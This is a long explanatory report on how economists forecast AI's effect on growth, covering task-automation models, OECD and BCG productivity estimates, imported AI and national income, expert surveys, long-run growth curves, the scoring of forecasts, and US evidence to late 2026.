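Y = [(A_K × K)^ρ + (A_L × L)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

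A_K and A_L are the efficiency of capital and labour. Industry accounts record output, labour and labour's share of income, s_L, which is enough to calculate A_L:

A_L = s_L^(σ/(σ−1)) × Y/L

In US private business, A_L grew 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023. Since TFP grew only 1.2% a year, A_K must have fallen by about 1.0% a year. It fell because automation spread machines over more tasks, leaving fewer for each, not because the machines got worse. Automation also concentrated workers on the remaining tasks, which raised A_L.

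To separate this effect from improvements in machines and people, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks had been automated. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. For private business, the share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti also assumed that the newly automated tasks had used at least as much labour as the average remaining one, based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard.

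Concentrating workers on fewer tasks adds 1.7/(1−0.3), or 2.4 percentage points a year, to the growth of A_L. That is slightly more than the whole 2.3%, which leaves at most −0.1% a year for people getting better at their tasks and for all other sources of TFP growth. Nearly all the TFP growth must therefore have come from better machines. Because capital receives only about 35% of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

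| | Private business, 1950–2023 | Computer industry, 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth a year | 1.2% | 12.8% |
| Growth in A_L a year | 2.3% | 15.0% |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Machines' lead over people, minimum | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in the first year, minimum | 87% | 20% |

For the last row, Jones and Tonetti let machines and people improve at their historical rates but limited machines to the tasks they already did in the first year. Because of Baumol's effect, further improvements in machines matter less and less. By 2023, capital's share of income in private business would have been close to zero instead of 42%, and at least 87% of TFP growth since 1950 would not have happened.

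The 87% depends on the elasticity. It falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134% with 0.5, and a figure above 100% means that TFP would have fallen. The result depends even more on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true automation rate is half as high, machines' lead shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the minimum loss is close to zero. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measure the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the queries many times to get a margin of error, but repetition would not reveal a mistake that ChatGPT makes every time.

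The Lucas critique also applies to this calculation. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that researchers would probably have worked on other things if firms had been unable to automate new tasks. The 87% is therefore a share of the growth that happened, not an estimate of the effect of a ban on further automation in 1950.

### Simulating the future from past automation

In the simulation, Jones and Tonetti made automation depend on research. Output funds research, which improves machines faster than it improves people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research.

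In one simulation, machines keep the lead measured in private business. Growth rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. It then accelerates without limit before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The starting rate is well above the 2.4% that Federal Reserve officials projected for 2027, so this simulation shows what a break with the past could bring.

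In the January version of the slow simulation, income in 2060 was 19% above trend. Jones (2026) lowered this to 15% in the slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and raised growth in 2040 in the fast simulation from 9.6% to 13%. These revisions affected the slow simulation's message less than the fast simulation's figures.

Jones and Tonetti also modelled three long-run outcomes: machines eventually do every task, 3% of tasks always need people, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Long-run growth is explosive in the first case and falls to about 0.5% in the second. Yet in the slow simulation, income follows almost the same path for 75 years in all three cases, so an economist with perfect output data up to 2075 still couldn't tell them apart.

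Whether growth can explode in the intermediate case depends on a single number, Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Above one, growth accelerates without limit. Approximately,

Φ = (people's yearly improvement + x/(1−σ)) / initial GDP growth

where x is the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti set people's improvement at 0.5%, a figure they chose by introspection. With 1.7% for x and initial growth of 3%, Φ is about 0.98. Their full calculation gives 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for the computer industry.

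The private business figure is too close to one to settle the question. With the other inputs unchanged, Φ is about 0.8 if the elasticity is 0.1 and 1.3 if it is 0.5. Even with a Φ of 0.95, growth would eventually reach 19% a year, although that would take far longer than a century. Historical data narrow the forecast for the next few decades much more than the long-run outcome.

### Innovation aimed at the bottlenecks

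In the simulations, research improves all tasks through one common stock of ideas. In response to the January draft, Coey (2026) objected in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that companies would have strong reasons to aim research at whatever tasks were holding back output. The bottlenecks could then disappear sooner than they do in the model.

Coey also doubted that the parameters are structural, which is the Lucas critique applied to AI. Jones and Tonetti used an estimate from earlier research of how much harder each discovery makes the next one. AI might weaken this effect by helping scientists find and combine existing work, and data from before AI could not reveal such a change. In their equation for new ideas, the exponent for this effect is −2. If AI raised it to −1.5, Φ would go from 0.95 to 1.14, and growth would eventually explode.

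A third suggestion was to add "digital workers" as a separate input that grows with investment in AI. This input is close to Hanson's U, and past accounts contain little or no data from which to estimate either.

The March version addresses part of this criticism by adding the fast simulation, in which machines improve much more quickly everywhere, though research still isn't aimed at particular tasks. Companies also had reasons to attack bottlenecks between 1950 and 2023, so the measured automation rate already includes the results of their efforts. Coey's objection is therefore strongest if AI makes bottlenecks easier to attack than they used to be. He accepts that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them, and until someone builds them, the size of the effect is unknown.

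Bayesian Investor instead objects to the data, because the industry series end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have affected them much. The post predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest simulation, and attributes nearly all of the difference to robots. Its forecast has robots matching a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, while Jones's slow simulation implies the 2040s or later. If robots did arrive that early, the elasticity between human and machine work would stop mattering, because the remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy.

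According to the newsletter Future Economist, Jones said at a lecture in Berkeley that the technologists had been right about AI's development in recent years but might be overlooking obstacles to its use. This disagreement will take a long time to settle with GDP data, since growth in the slow simulation is still little more than 2% in 2040. The abilities and running costs of robots in the early 2030s would be a much earlier test.

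## Making an estimate for one country

Hanson modelled the world economy, which has to build its own machines and pay for them out of its own saving. A single country can buy AI from abroad and borrow the money to do it, but then part of the gain goes to foreigners. Countries also differ in their industries and wages, so a forecaster cannot simply scale a world or American estimate down to one country's size.

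### Inputs that differ between countries

A country's exposure is the average exposure of its industries, weighted by their shares of output. Suppose AI could help with 60% of the work in finance, software and professional services and 20% of the work elsewhere. A country that gets a quarter of its output from those services has an exposure of 30%, and one that gets a tenth has 24%. The difference is modest because every economy has some office work.

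Adoption varies more, and so do the ways of measuring it. Across the countries with data, 20.2% of firms reported using AI in 2025, according to the OECD (2026). The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) cites an estimate that American firms using AI employed about 78% of workers in November 2025. The second figure is higher partly because it weights firms by employment, and large firms adopt sooner. Surveys also define AI use differently. A forecaster who compares the share of firms using AI in one country with the share of workers employed by such firms in another may find a gap that doesn't exist.

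Exposure and adoption also tend to rise together. In *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), which used Microsoft's data on AI use, an exposure score 0.10 higher was associated with 203 more users per 1,000 working-age people. Changing only one of the two inputs would therefore understate the difference between countries. But national income and the share of white-collar jobs predict exposure well, so part of the relationship may reflect wealth, for example because richer countries have better internet access.

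The price of an AI service is similar in many countries, but wages differ greatly. If a tool costs $2 per task and saves 15 minutes of work, it saves money only where labour costs more than $8 an hour. In Hanson's example, a country with a tenth of the wages would start using machine labour about six years later, if its wages grew at the same rate.

How much a TFP gain raises GDP depends on the country's labour share. Once investment has caught up, a 5% TFP gain raises GDP by 7.5% with a labour share of 0.67 and by 10% with a share of 0.5. The labour share is hard to measure where many people are self-employed, because their income mixes pay with profit.

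The conversion also assumes firms can finance the investment. The world can finance it only by consuming less, but a small country can borrow abroad, though it then owes the returns to its lenders.

Spending on AI adds to a country's GDP only after imports are subtracted. If a data centre costs 100 and 70 of that pays for imported chips, building it adds only 30. This matters even in the United States, where VoxEU's *From AI investment to GDP growth* (2026) finds that technology investment adds to GDP but that a sizeable part of it goes to imports.

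### AI capital, TFP and changed weights

AI can raise a country's output by adding capital, by raising TFP or by changing the weights in the production function. National studies often merge these effects. Take an invented economy in which

Y = A × C^0.02 × K^0.38 × L^0.60

where C is AI capital and K is all other capital. Doubling C raises output by 1.4%. If firms find better ways of working with the AI they already have, A rises instead.

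Suppose AI takes over more tasks, so the exponent on C rises to 0.05 and labour's falls to 0.57. If machines and people cost the same for those tasks when the switch happens, output hardly changes. But the next doubling of C adds 3.5% to output instead of 1.4%. A statistician who still used the old exponent would record the remaining 2.1 percentage points as TFP growth and conclude that firms had become more efficient.

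| Effect | Data that would show it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| More AI capital | Investment in chips, servers, software and data, with their prices and useful lives | Firms rent much of it |
| Higher TFP | Output, hours, skills and capital services | Errors in any of these end up in TFP |
| Changed weights | Shares of cost by industry, with records of which tasks machines do | Cost shares also move when relative prices change |

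Capital services are the work that equipment does in a year, as opposed to its market value. The OECD (2025) gives the example of a taxi, whose services are its trips and the distance it covers. For an AI server, they would be the calculations it performs.

Counting servers is not enough to measure a country's AI capital. *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system as a bundle of software, skills, data and computing, each of little use without the others. When a firm rents computing from a cloud company, its accounts show a running expense and no investment. If the data centre is abroad, the capital belongs in another country's statistics. New international accounting rules call for more detail on data, software and AI, but the OECD does not expect comparable figures for a broad set of countries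 before the early 2030s.

Until then, an econometrician can easily mistake one effect for another. In Katz and Jung's 67-country equation, for example, AI affects output only by multiplying workers' productivity, so the equation cannot separate the three effects.

### The OECD's estimates for the G7

The most detailed comparison of large rich countries is *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025). It covers Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The method is similar to Acemoglu's four-input product. For each industry, the researchers multiplied the gain on a task by the share of tasks exposed and by the expected adoption of AI, then added up the results across industries.

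They set the gain at 30%, the average of the most precise results from workplace studies. Unlike Acemoglu, they did not multiply the saving by labour's share of costs, because a worker who finishes sooner also frees the desk and the computer. Exposure ranges from 50% to 80% in knowledge-intensive services such as finance and software, and from about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. The lower figure in each range is for the language models of 2023 alone, and the higher one adds software built on them.

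The researchers counted a firm as an AI adopter only if it regularly used AI in its core business. National surveys ask about this in different ways, so the researchers adjusted the answers to make them comparable. The UK and Japan had no suitable survey, so the researchers predicted adoption there from digital infrastructure, skills and industry mix. They then assumed that AI would spread along the same S-shaped path as an earlier technology. The rises in adoption below come from the OECD's slide presentation *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

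| Scenario | AI spreads like | Rise in adoption on that path | AI's abilities | Extra labour productivity growth, lowest to highest G7 country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | 23 points | 2023 models | 0.2–0.4 points a year |
| Medium | Computers and the internet | 40 points | Expanded | 0.5–1.0 |
| Fast | Mobile phones | 60 points | Expanded | 0.8–1.3 |

If half of all work is exposed, the medium scenario gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, a 6% rise in TFP over ten years. Multiplying by 1.5 to allow for investment gives 0.9 points of labour productivity growth a year, close to the top of the range. The slow scenario's results are low partly because it also assumes less capable AI. For the country with the largest gain, faster adoption alone would raise the gain from 0.4 to about 0.7 points, and more capable AI accounts for the rest of the rise to 1.0.

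Across the three scenarios, the gain is 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan. Filippucci and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in industry mix and AI adoption. The five industries most exposed to AI produce about 25% of output in the United States and 23% in the UK, but only around 15% in Italy, Japan and Germany. In the scenarios, adoption in 2034 is between 30% and about 60% in the United States, Canada, the UK and Germany, and between 15% and 50% in France, Italy and Japan.

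Adoption probably matters more than industry mix. Even if every other industry were as little exposed as farming and construction, lowering the share of the five most exposed industries from 25% to 15% would reduce a country's exposure by only 12% to 20%. But the gains in Italy and Japan are about 40% to 50% smaller than in the US. Industry mix would explain more of that gap if the most exposed industries also adopt AI sooner. For the UK and Japan, industry mix affects the result twice, because the researchers also used it to predict adoption.

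Germany has few knowledge-intensive services but high adoption, while France has more of these services but lower adoption. These differences may roughly cancel out. IPE's *AI in Europe*, a briefing for investors, puts the OECD estimate at 0.7 to 1.1 points for both countries. This range is second-hand and presumably leaves out the slow scenario, because the briefing gives 1 to 1.25 points for the United States and the UK.

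Newer work on the United States supports only the top of the range. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects gains for 65 industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year to TFP growth, equivalent to about 1.35 points of labour productivity growth. These figures are upper limits, so they do not make the slow scenario any less likely.

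### Poorer countries

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) compared countries at all income levels in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper. They put each economy's exposure to AI, its preparedness to use it, and its access to data and technology into a model of the world economy with several industries, in which prices and trade adjust. They estimate that the effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. Better preparedness and access would narrow the gap, but they expect it to persist.

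A ratio of this kind is more reliable than either of the growth figures used to calculate it. If the assumed gain per task is double the true value, both groups' gains are too high by about the same factor, so the ratio hardly changes. The ratio still depends on how the researchers convert a country's preparedness into productivity, and there is little direct evidence for that step.

The OECD's formula gives a rough estimate of the gain in a single poor country. Suppose knowledge-intensive services produce 5% of its output, and everything else is as exposed to AI as farming and construction. With the OECD's lower exposure figures, 12% of its work is exposed. If adoption rises by 10 percentage points in ten years, TFP rises by 0.36%, which adds about 0.05 points a year to labour productivity growth. With the higher exposure figures and a 40-point rise in adoption, the gain is about 0.6 points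 a year. The gain per task is 30% in both cases, so the elevenfold difference comes entirely from exposure and adoption.

The low end looks more plausible for many such countries. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the global productivity divide*, list the obstacles as poor digital infrastructure, low education, undeveloped regulation and a lack of finance for the high costs of adoption. A young workforce and knowledge from abroad could help, but they think the weaknesses may outweigh these advantages. The formula also leaves out wages. Where labour is cheap, firms have less reason to pay for AI, even if they have the skills and connectivity to use it.

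### Imported AI and national income

Most countries will buy much of their AI from abroad. Suppose firms in a country with a GDP of 100 pay 6 for AI services that replace labour worth 10, and the displaced workers find equally productive jobs. The old work still gets done, and the workers produce another 10 elsewhere. If the AI comes from abroad, GDP is 104 after subtracting the 6 spent on imports. If a domestic company makes it with labour and equipment that could have produced 2 in other uses, GDP is 108.

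GDP measures production inside a country, whoever owns the firms, while national income measures what residents earn, including from property abroad. When the AI is made at home, its users save 4, and its maker charges 6, has costs of 2 and so earns a profit of 4. If that profit goes to foreign owners, GDP is still 108, but national income is 104.

| AI made | Owners of the AI company | GDP | National income |
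|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad | Foreigners | 104 | 104 |
| Abroad | Residents | 104 | 108 |
| At home | Foreigners | 108 | 104 |
| At home | Residents | 108 | 108 |

Attracting a foreign company's data centres can therefore raise GDP without making residents any richer than importing the service would. Taxes change this somewhat, since a 25% tax on the profit of 4 would keep 1 in the country and bring national income to 105.

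The effect on GDP depends as much on the workers' new jobs as on where the AI is made. If the displaced workers produce only 5 in their new jobs, imported AI lowers GDP to 99. Firms still buy it because each pays 6 instead of 10 and does not bear the loss. Imported AI raises GDP only if the workers produce more than 6 elsewhere.

Countries that export office work also risk losing GDP if their foreign customers switch to AI. If a country has a GDP of 100, including 10 from call-centre services sold abroad, and AI replaces those services, GDP falls to 97 if the workers then produce 7 in other jobs. The savings go to the customers' countries. In an exposure score, the call centres would count as an opportunity for growth.

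Company accounting can also distort GDP. The OECD explains that multinationals may report their profits in low-tax countries, which raises recorded output and TFP there without any change in production. Multinationals make the usual productivity figures hard to interpret in Ireland, which had one of the steepest falls in labour productivity among OECD countries in 2023 and the largest rise in early figures for 2025. If an AI company records its European sales in such a country, an econometrician could mistake an accounting decision for a productivity gain.

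### From the same steps to £1 trillion

The consultancy BCG estimates that AI could add £400 billion to £1 trillion to the UK's GDP over ten years. Its *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* sets out the calculation, which closely follows the OECD's. For each of 19 industries, BCG multiplied the productivity gain of a worker who uses AI by the industry's exposure and by the rise in adoption between 2026 and 2036. It weighted the results by each industry's share of output, added them up and divided by a labour share of 0.57 to get the gain in labour productivity.

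For example, a 15% gain on 17% of all work, with adoption up by 68 percentage points, raises TFP by 1.7%. Dividing by 0.57 gives a 3% rise in labour productivity over the decade. That is 0.3 points a year, the bottom of BCG's range of 0.3 to 0.8 points.

The headline figure is the sum of ten years of extra output. Because adoption follows an S-curve, the gains are small at first. On BCG's curve, the ten yearly gains add up to about 5.1 times the gain in the last year. GDP in 2036 would therefore be about £80 billion to £195 billion higher than without AI. Comparing £1 trillion with one year's GDP would overstate the effect on annual GDP about fivefold.

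BCG's three scenarios differ in how thoroughly firms use AI. In the lowest scenario, every industry uses off-the-shelf tools. In the middle one, six highly exposed industries, including finance and public administration, also use systems tailored to their work. In the highest, twelve industries do. Tailored systems reach more jobs, and in a few industries BCG assumes that they also help each worker more. These two differences account for the full range of estimates, from £400 billion to £1 trillion.

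Adoption affects the overall size of the figures most, because all three scenarios assume that it rises from 8% to 76%. BCG based this path on the spread of the internet in the UK. The OECD also based its medium scenario on computers and the internet, but adoption rises by only 40 percentage points in that scenario and by 60 in its fastest. The table shows the effect of changing one of BCG's inputs at a time without changing the timing.

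| Input changed | Lowest scenario | Highest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| None | £400 billion | £1,000 billion |
| Adoption rises 40 points | £235 billion | £590 billion |
| Adoption rises 23 points | £135 billion | £340 billion |
| Labour share is 0.67 | £340 billion | £850 billion |

The 8% starting point is the share of UK firms that process data with machine learning. About 35% of firms in the same survey used any kind of AI. BCG chose the narrower measure because it is closer to the kind of use that raises productivity. That is reasonable, but it leaves much more room for adoption to grow. A rise from 35% to 76% would be 41 points.

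The labour share of 0.57 is the figure for exposed tasks in Acemoglu's draft. BCG divides by it where Acemoglu multiplied, so a smaller share raises BCG's result instead of lowering it. Since the division allows for new investment throughout the economy, the labour share of the whole economy would be a better choice.

BCG calls its estimates conservative. They assume no improvement in AI's abilities, and the default gain per worker is 15%, half the OECD's. But where a source gave a range of gains, BCG used the upper limit, and some of the evidence comes from its own projects for clients. BCG also sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in showing that tailored systems are worthwhile.

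BCG warns that the result is not a GDP forecast, because the model leaves out the costs of adjustment and changes in wages and prices. Neither BCG's formula nor the OECD's accounts for what firms pay for AI or whether that money goes abroad. In the example of imported AI, leaving out the payment would give a GDP of 110 instead of 104.

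## Giving forecasts probabilities and checking them against events

BCG's range for the UK and Anthropic's three scenarios don't include probabilities. If forecasters don't say how likely a scenario is, it is hard to show they were wrong, and a government planning for several outcomes can't tell from the forecast which to take most seriously. Forecasters have assigned probabilities to future growth in two ways, by asking people and by extrapolating from the long history of the world economy.

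### Asking people

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute and its co-authors surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026 and compared them: academic economists (69), employees of AI companies and AI policy researchers (52 combined), "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions (38), and members of the public (401).

Respondents first forecast US growth based on everything they believed about the future. They then gave a probability to each of three descriptions of AI in 2030 and forecast growth again assuming each one came true.

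| AI progress by 2030 | Example | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person a day | 39% |
| Moderate | AI does almost all such jobs that take five days | 47% |
| Rapid | AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks | 14% |

The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year. If AI progress is rapid, the experts expected about 4%, and the economists alone expected 3.5%. The economists were much less sure of their 3.5% forecast than of their 2.5% one, with an 80% interval of 1.0% to 7.0% for growth in 2050.

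These economists therefore expected machines that outperform people at most tasks to add about one percentage point to growth. In Hanson's example, by contrast, machines that can do every job multiply growth by ten. To explain their forecasts, the economists cited slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars. The researchers had told them that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely firms would use it.

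A median can hide a small chance of very fast growth. If growth is 3.5% in the rapid scenario and 2.5% on average, it has to be about 2.3% in the other two. Replacing the 3.5% with 15% would raise the average from 2.5% to 4.1%, although 86% of the probability has not moved. (This treats the medians as averages, so it is only approximate.)

The researchers also found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Cunningham had thought the opposite. If the survey is right, further progress in AI will not settle the argument, because people who agree about how much AI has improved can still expect different growth.

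Judging how well forecasters assign probabilities takes many forecasts. One common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave rapid progress a 14% chance will score 0.74 if it happens and 0.02 if it doesn't, while one who said 50% will score 0.25 either way. One of them will have the better score in 2030, but with only one result, that could easily be the worse forecaster.

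### Extrapolating from two million years

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output going back to two million BC. Most came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had worked out early output from population. Hanson described history as a series of "modes", each with its own steady growth rate. In his preferred version there are three:

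| Mode | Output doubles every | Starts to dominate | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 9.2 so far |

Hanson forecast a fourth mode of growth, after hunting, farming and industry, by assuming that it would resemble the earlier ones. If it speeds growth up by as much as they did, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If industry lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the new mode should have begun in 1996 or 1976, before he wrote the paper. Using the growth of animal brains as a third precedent gave a start date of 2072. Counting doublings another way gave 2067, 2075 and 2120, and a simpler version of the model gave dates from 1963 to 2162.

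Hanson's other writing from the same year varied just as much. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, posted on a mailing list, Hanson (1998) expected a faster growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) reasoned from the supply and demand for investment and put fast growth about 150 years away. This spread is hardly surprising, since there are only two or three past transitions to learn from.

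David Roodman's 2020 model has no separate modes. In a post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman credited Hanson as the first to study output, rather than population, over such a long period. His model is a "power law", in which growth speeds up as output rises. Chance events also carry over from one period to the next, so the model gives a range of paths. Along its central curve, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before output becomes infinite:

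g = k / (T − t)

Here t is the current year, T is the year the curve reaches infinity, and k is a constant. Davidson reports that the fitted curve reaches infinity in 2047. Infinite output is impossible, so the curve must stop fitting the data before then, but it shows that growth has sped up in the past. According to the data behind it, world growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

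Davidson used this work in 2021 to judge whether growth could exceed 30% a year by 2100. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a 50% chance by 2050, and 80% by 2100, of AI that makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year. Davidson asked whether economics gave good reason to dismiss such forecasts. He relied more on the steady 2% growth of the past 150 years for the near future, because those data are better, and more on the longer history of accelerating growth for later decades. He concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too.

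By contrast, every expert in a survey that Davidson examined was at least 90% sure that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the organisers had shown them growth rates only for the twentieth century, and had not mentioned AI.

The early data are a serious weakness. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built one of these long-run models wrote that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than verbal debate. The curves also depend on the link between output and population, which broke around 1880, so the old acceleration is a guide to the future only if AI restores that link.

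### Forecasts whose dates have arrived

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the best-known curve of this kind, a hyperbola, to world population. It reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, when the actual population was a little over eight billion. Hanson fitted the same type of curve to output, and it reached infinity in 2004.

The later models can be tested against current growth. World output grows about 3% a year. Roodman's curve reaches infinity in 2047, and growth of 0.3% in 1400, 647 years before that date, implies growth of about 9% in 2026, 21 years before it. Hanson's preferred version implies about 6%. Some of the gap between Hanson's figure and actual growth comes from his data, which already had output doubling every 15 years, or growing 4.7% a year. But both models also have growth rising in recent decades, when actual growth did not rise.

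Hanson tested the models by refitting them to data from before 1900. The simpler version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the following century, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry 40 years too late. He concluded that this method is better at estimating how fast a new mode grows than when it starts.

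In the paper, Hanson also cited forecasts that a desktop computer would match the brain's raw computing ability in the mid-2020s, a date that has now come, and that computers might then replace most human labour. He added that in formal models, including his own, the economy's doubling time might then fall to a year or so. It is still about 23 years at 3% annual growth.

Suppose a forecaster's median date for that change was 2025, and the change did not happen by then. This is weak evidence against the forecaster, because a median leaves a 50% chance that the event comes later. A rival who gave the change only a 10% chance by 2025 gave the actual outcome 90%, while the first forecaster gave it 50%. Someone who trusted both equally beforehand should now place 64% of their trust in the rival and 36% in the first forecaster. Five missed medians in a row on unrelated questions would be much stronger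 evidence against a forecaster, because a well-calibrated one has a 3% chance of that.

Vaguer forecasts can't be scored this way. Moll and Imas quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Because it says only "could", no growth rate would contradict it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made firmer forecasts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compared his expectations with US data and found no acceleration. Growth passed 3.5% only in 2004, early in the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

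According to ForkLog, Elon Musk forecast on 24 December 2025 that US growth would reach double digits within 12 to 18 months, or by June 2027. Nine months later he forecast 4% growth for 2027. Both forecasts can be right only if growth surges and then collapses within the year, so he had in effect abandoned the first one before its deadline.

### The consultancies' forecasts for 2030

PwC's forecast that AI will raise world GDP by 14% in 2030 has a date and a number, but it will still be hard to score. PwC started from a baseline of roughly $112 trillion, so its total with AI is about $128 trillion. If GDP in 2030 turns out to be $120 trillion in the same prices, AI may have added 7% to PwC's baseline, half the effect PwC forecast, or it may have added the full 14% to an economy that would otherwise have reached only $105 trillion.

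If the baseline growth rate in PwC's 2017 forecast was one percentage point too high, the baseline will be about 13% too high by 2030, nearly as much as the whole predicted effect of AI. Long-range baselines are often wrong by this much, and nobody will be able to observe whether a gap between actual GDP and the baseline came from AI or from an error in the baseline.

McKinsey's figure of $13 trillion has the same problem, but it assumes 70% adoption, which surveys can check without a baseline if they use McKinsey's definition of adoption. Adoption far below 70% would undermine the growth forecast, which could still be wrong even if adoption reached 70%.

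Accenture at least published its baseline growth rates for 2035. But its forecast assumes full absorption of AI, so if growth is lower than forecast, Accenture could say that absorption was incomplete.

### The American record to late 2026

Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, published a review of the US evidence in November 2026, based mostly on analysis from June. They found that data-centre investment and the use of AI by consumers and firms had grown steeply, though most firms used it lightly or not at all. Demand from data centres had pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise overall inflation. The effects on employment were small and mixed.

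Productivity growth had also picked up, but Carollo and colleagues think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They still expect large and lasting gains later.

Others think the gains have begun. In February, Fortune (2026) reported Erik Brynjolfsson's argument that the productivity take-off had become visible. He pointed to a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If fewer workers produced the same output, productivity was higher. In March, Imas also saw signs of AI in the revised national data.

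The revision raises output per job by only a quarter of one per cent, because it removes 403,000 jobs from a US payroll total of nearly 160 million. Economists also disagreed about total productivity growth in 2025. Brynjolfsson put it at about 2.7%, while The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put it near 1.9%. This 0.8-point gap is as large as many forecasts of AI's entire yearly effect.

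Investment is much easier to see. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that it will average 3.6% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the canal, railway, electricity, motorway or telecoms booms reached. But *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that building data centres had raised the level of US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026.

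Furman used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, and compared actual data-centre spending with its trend from 2015 to 2022. By the third quarter of 2026, spending exceeded that trend by 1.3% of GDP. He assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports and that about 90% of the computers were imported, which leaves 0.3% of GDP for American producers. The rise in AI share prices also made households richer and more willing to spend, and including this effect brings the total to 0.6% of GDP.

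The 0.3% is a difference in level built up over more than two years, so it adds only a little over 0.1 percentage points to yearly growth. According to The Economist, Furman had earlier attributed about 90% of US growth in early 2025 to data-centre spending. The two figures measure different things. If GDP rises by 10 and spending on servers rises by 9, of which 7 goes on imports, the servers seem to account for 90% of growth but add only 2 to GDP. The net effect could be smaller still, because without the boom interest rates might have been lower and other investment higher.

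The 0.3% includes no productivity gain, because Furman left out any benefit from using the data centres. Building them raises demand by employing people and using materials, as any construction would, and that effect ends when the building does. In Furman's simulation, losing both the construction boom and the stock market gains would lower growth by about half a percentage point in the following year.

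Investment shows what investors expect. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer those expectations from the spending of the five largest US technology firms. They find that the spending makes sense if the firms expect a possible boom that multiplies the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7. But investors can be wrong, as they were about fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. Because the spending is based on a forecast, it can't confirm other forecasts of a boom.

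### Signs of a changed production function

A Federal Reserve note (2026) proposes watching for AI's effects to spread from investment to jobs and productivity. William Nordhaus had already designed more specific tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He asked whether the US economy was close to a "singularity", which he defined as growth above 20% a year.

The outcome of Nordhaus's model depends on whether information technology can easily replace other inputs. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical run, in which capital improves by 10% a year, the number of workers stays constant and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Growth then accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, because capital earns an ever larger share of income. Nordhaus derived six signs of this process and looked for them in US data up to about 2012.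 He also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards industries with fast productivity growth, and found they weren't.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates some of the tests every month. The table compares his results with the tracker's readings from 1 July 2026.

| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus, data to about 2012 | Stanford, July 2026 |
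|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Information technology becomes a larger part of capital | Yes | Mild to strong evidence |
| Capital gets cheaper relative to wages, faster and faster | No, the fall had slowed | Not tracked |
| Capital per unit of output rises rapidly | No | Not tracked |
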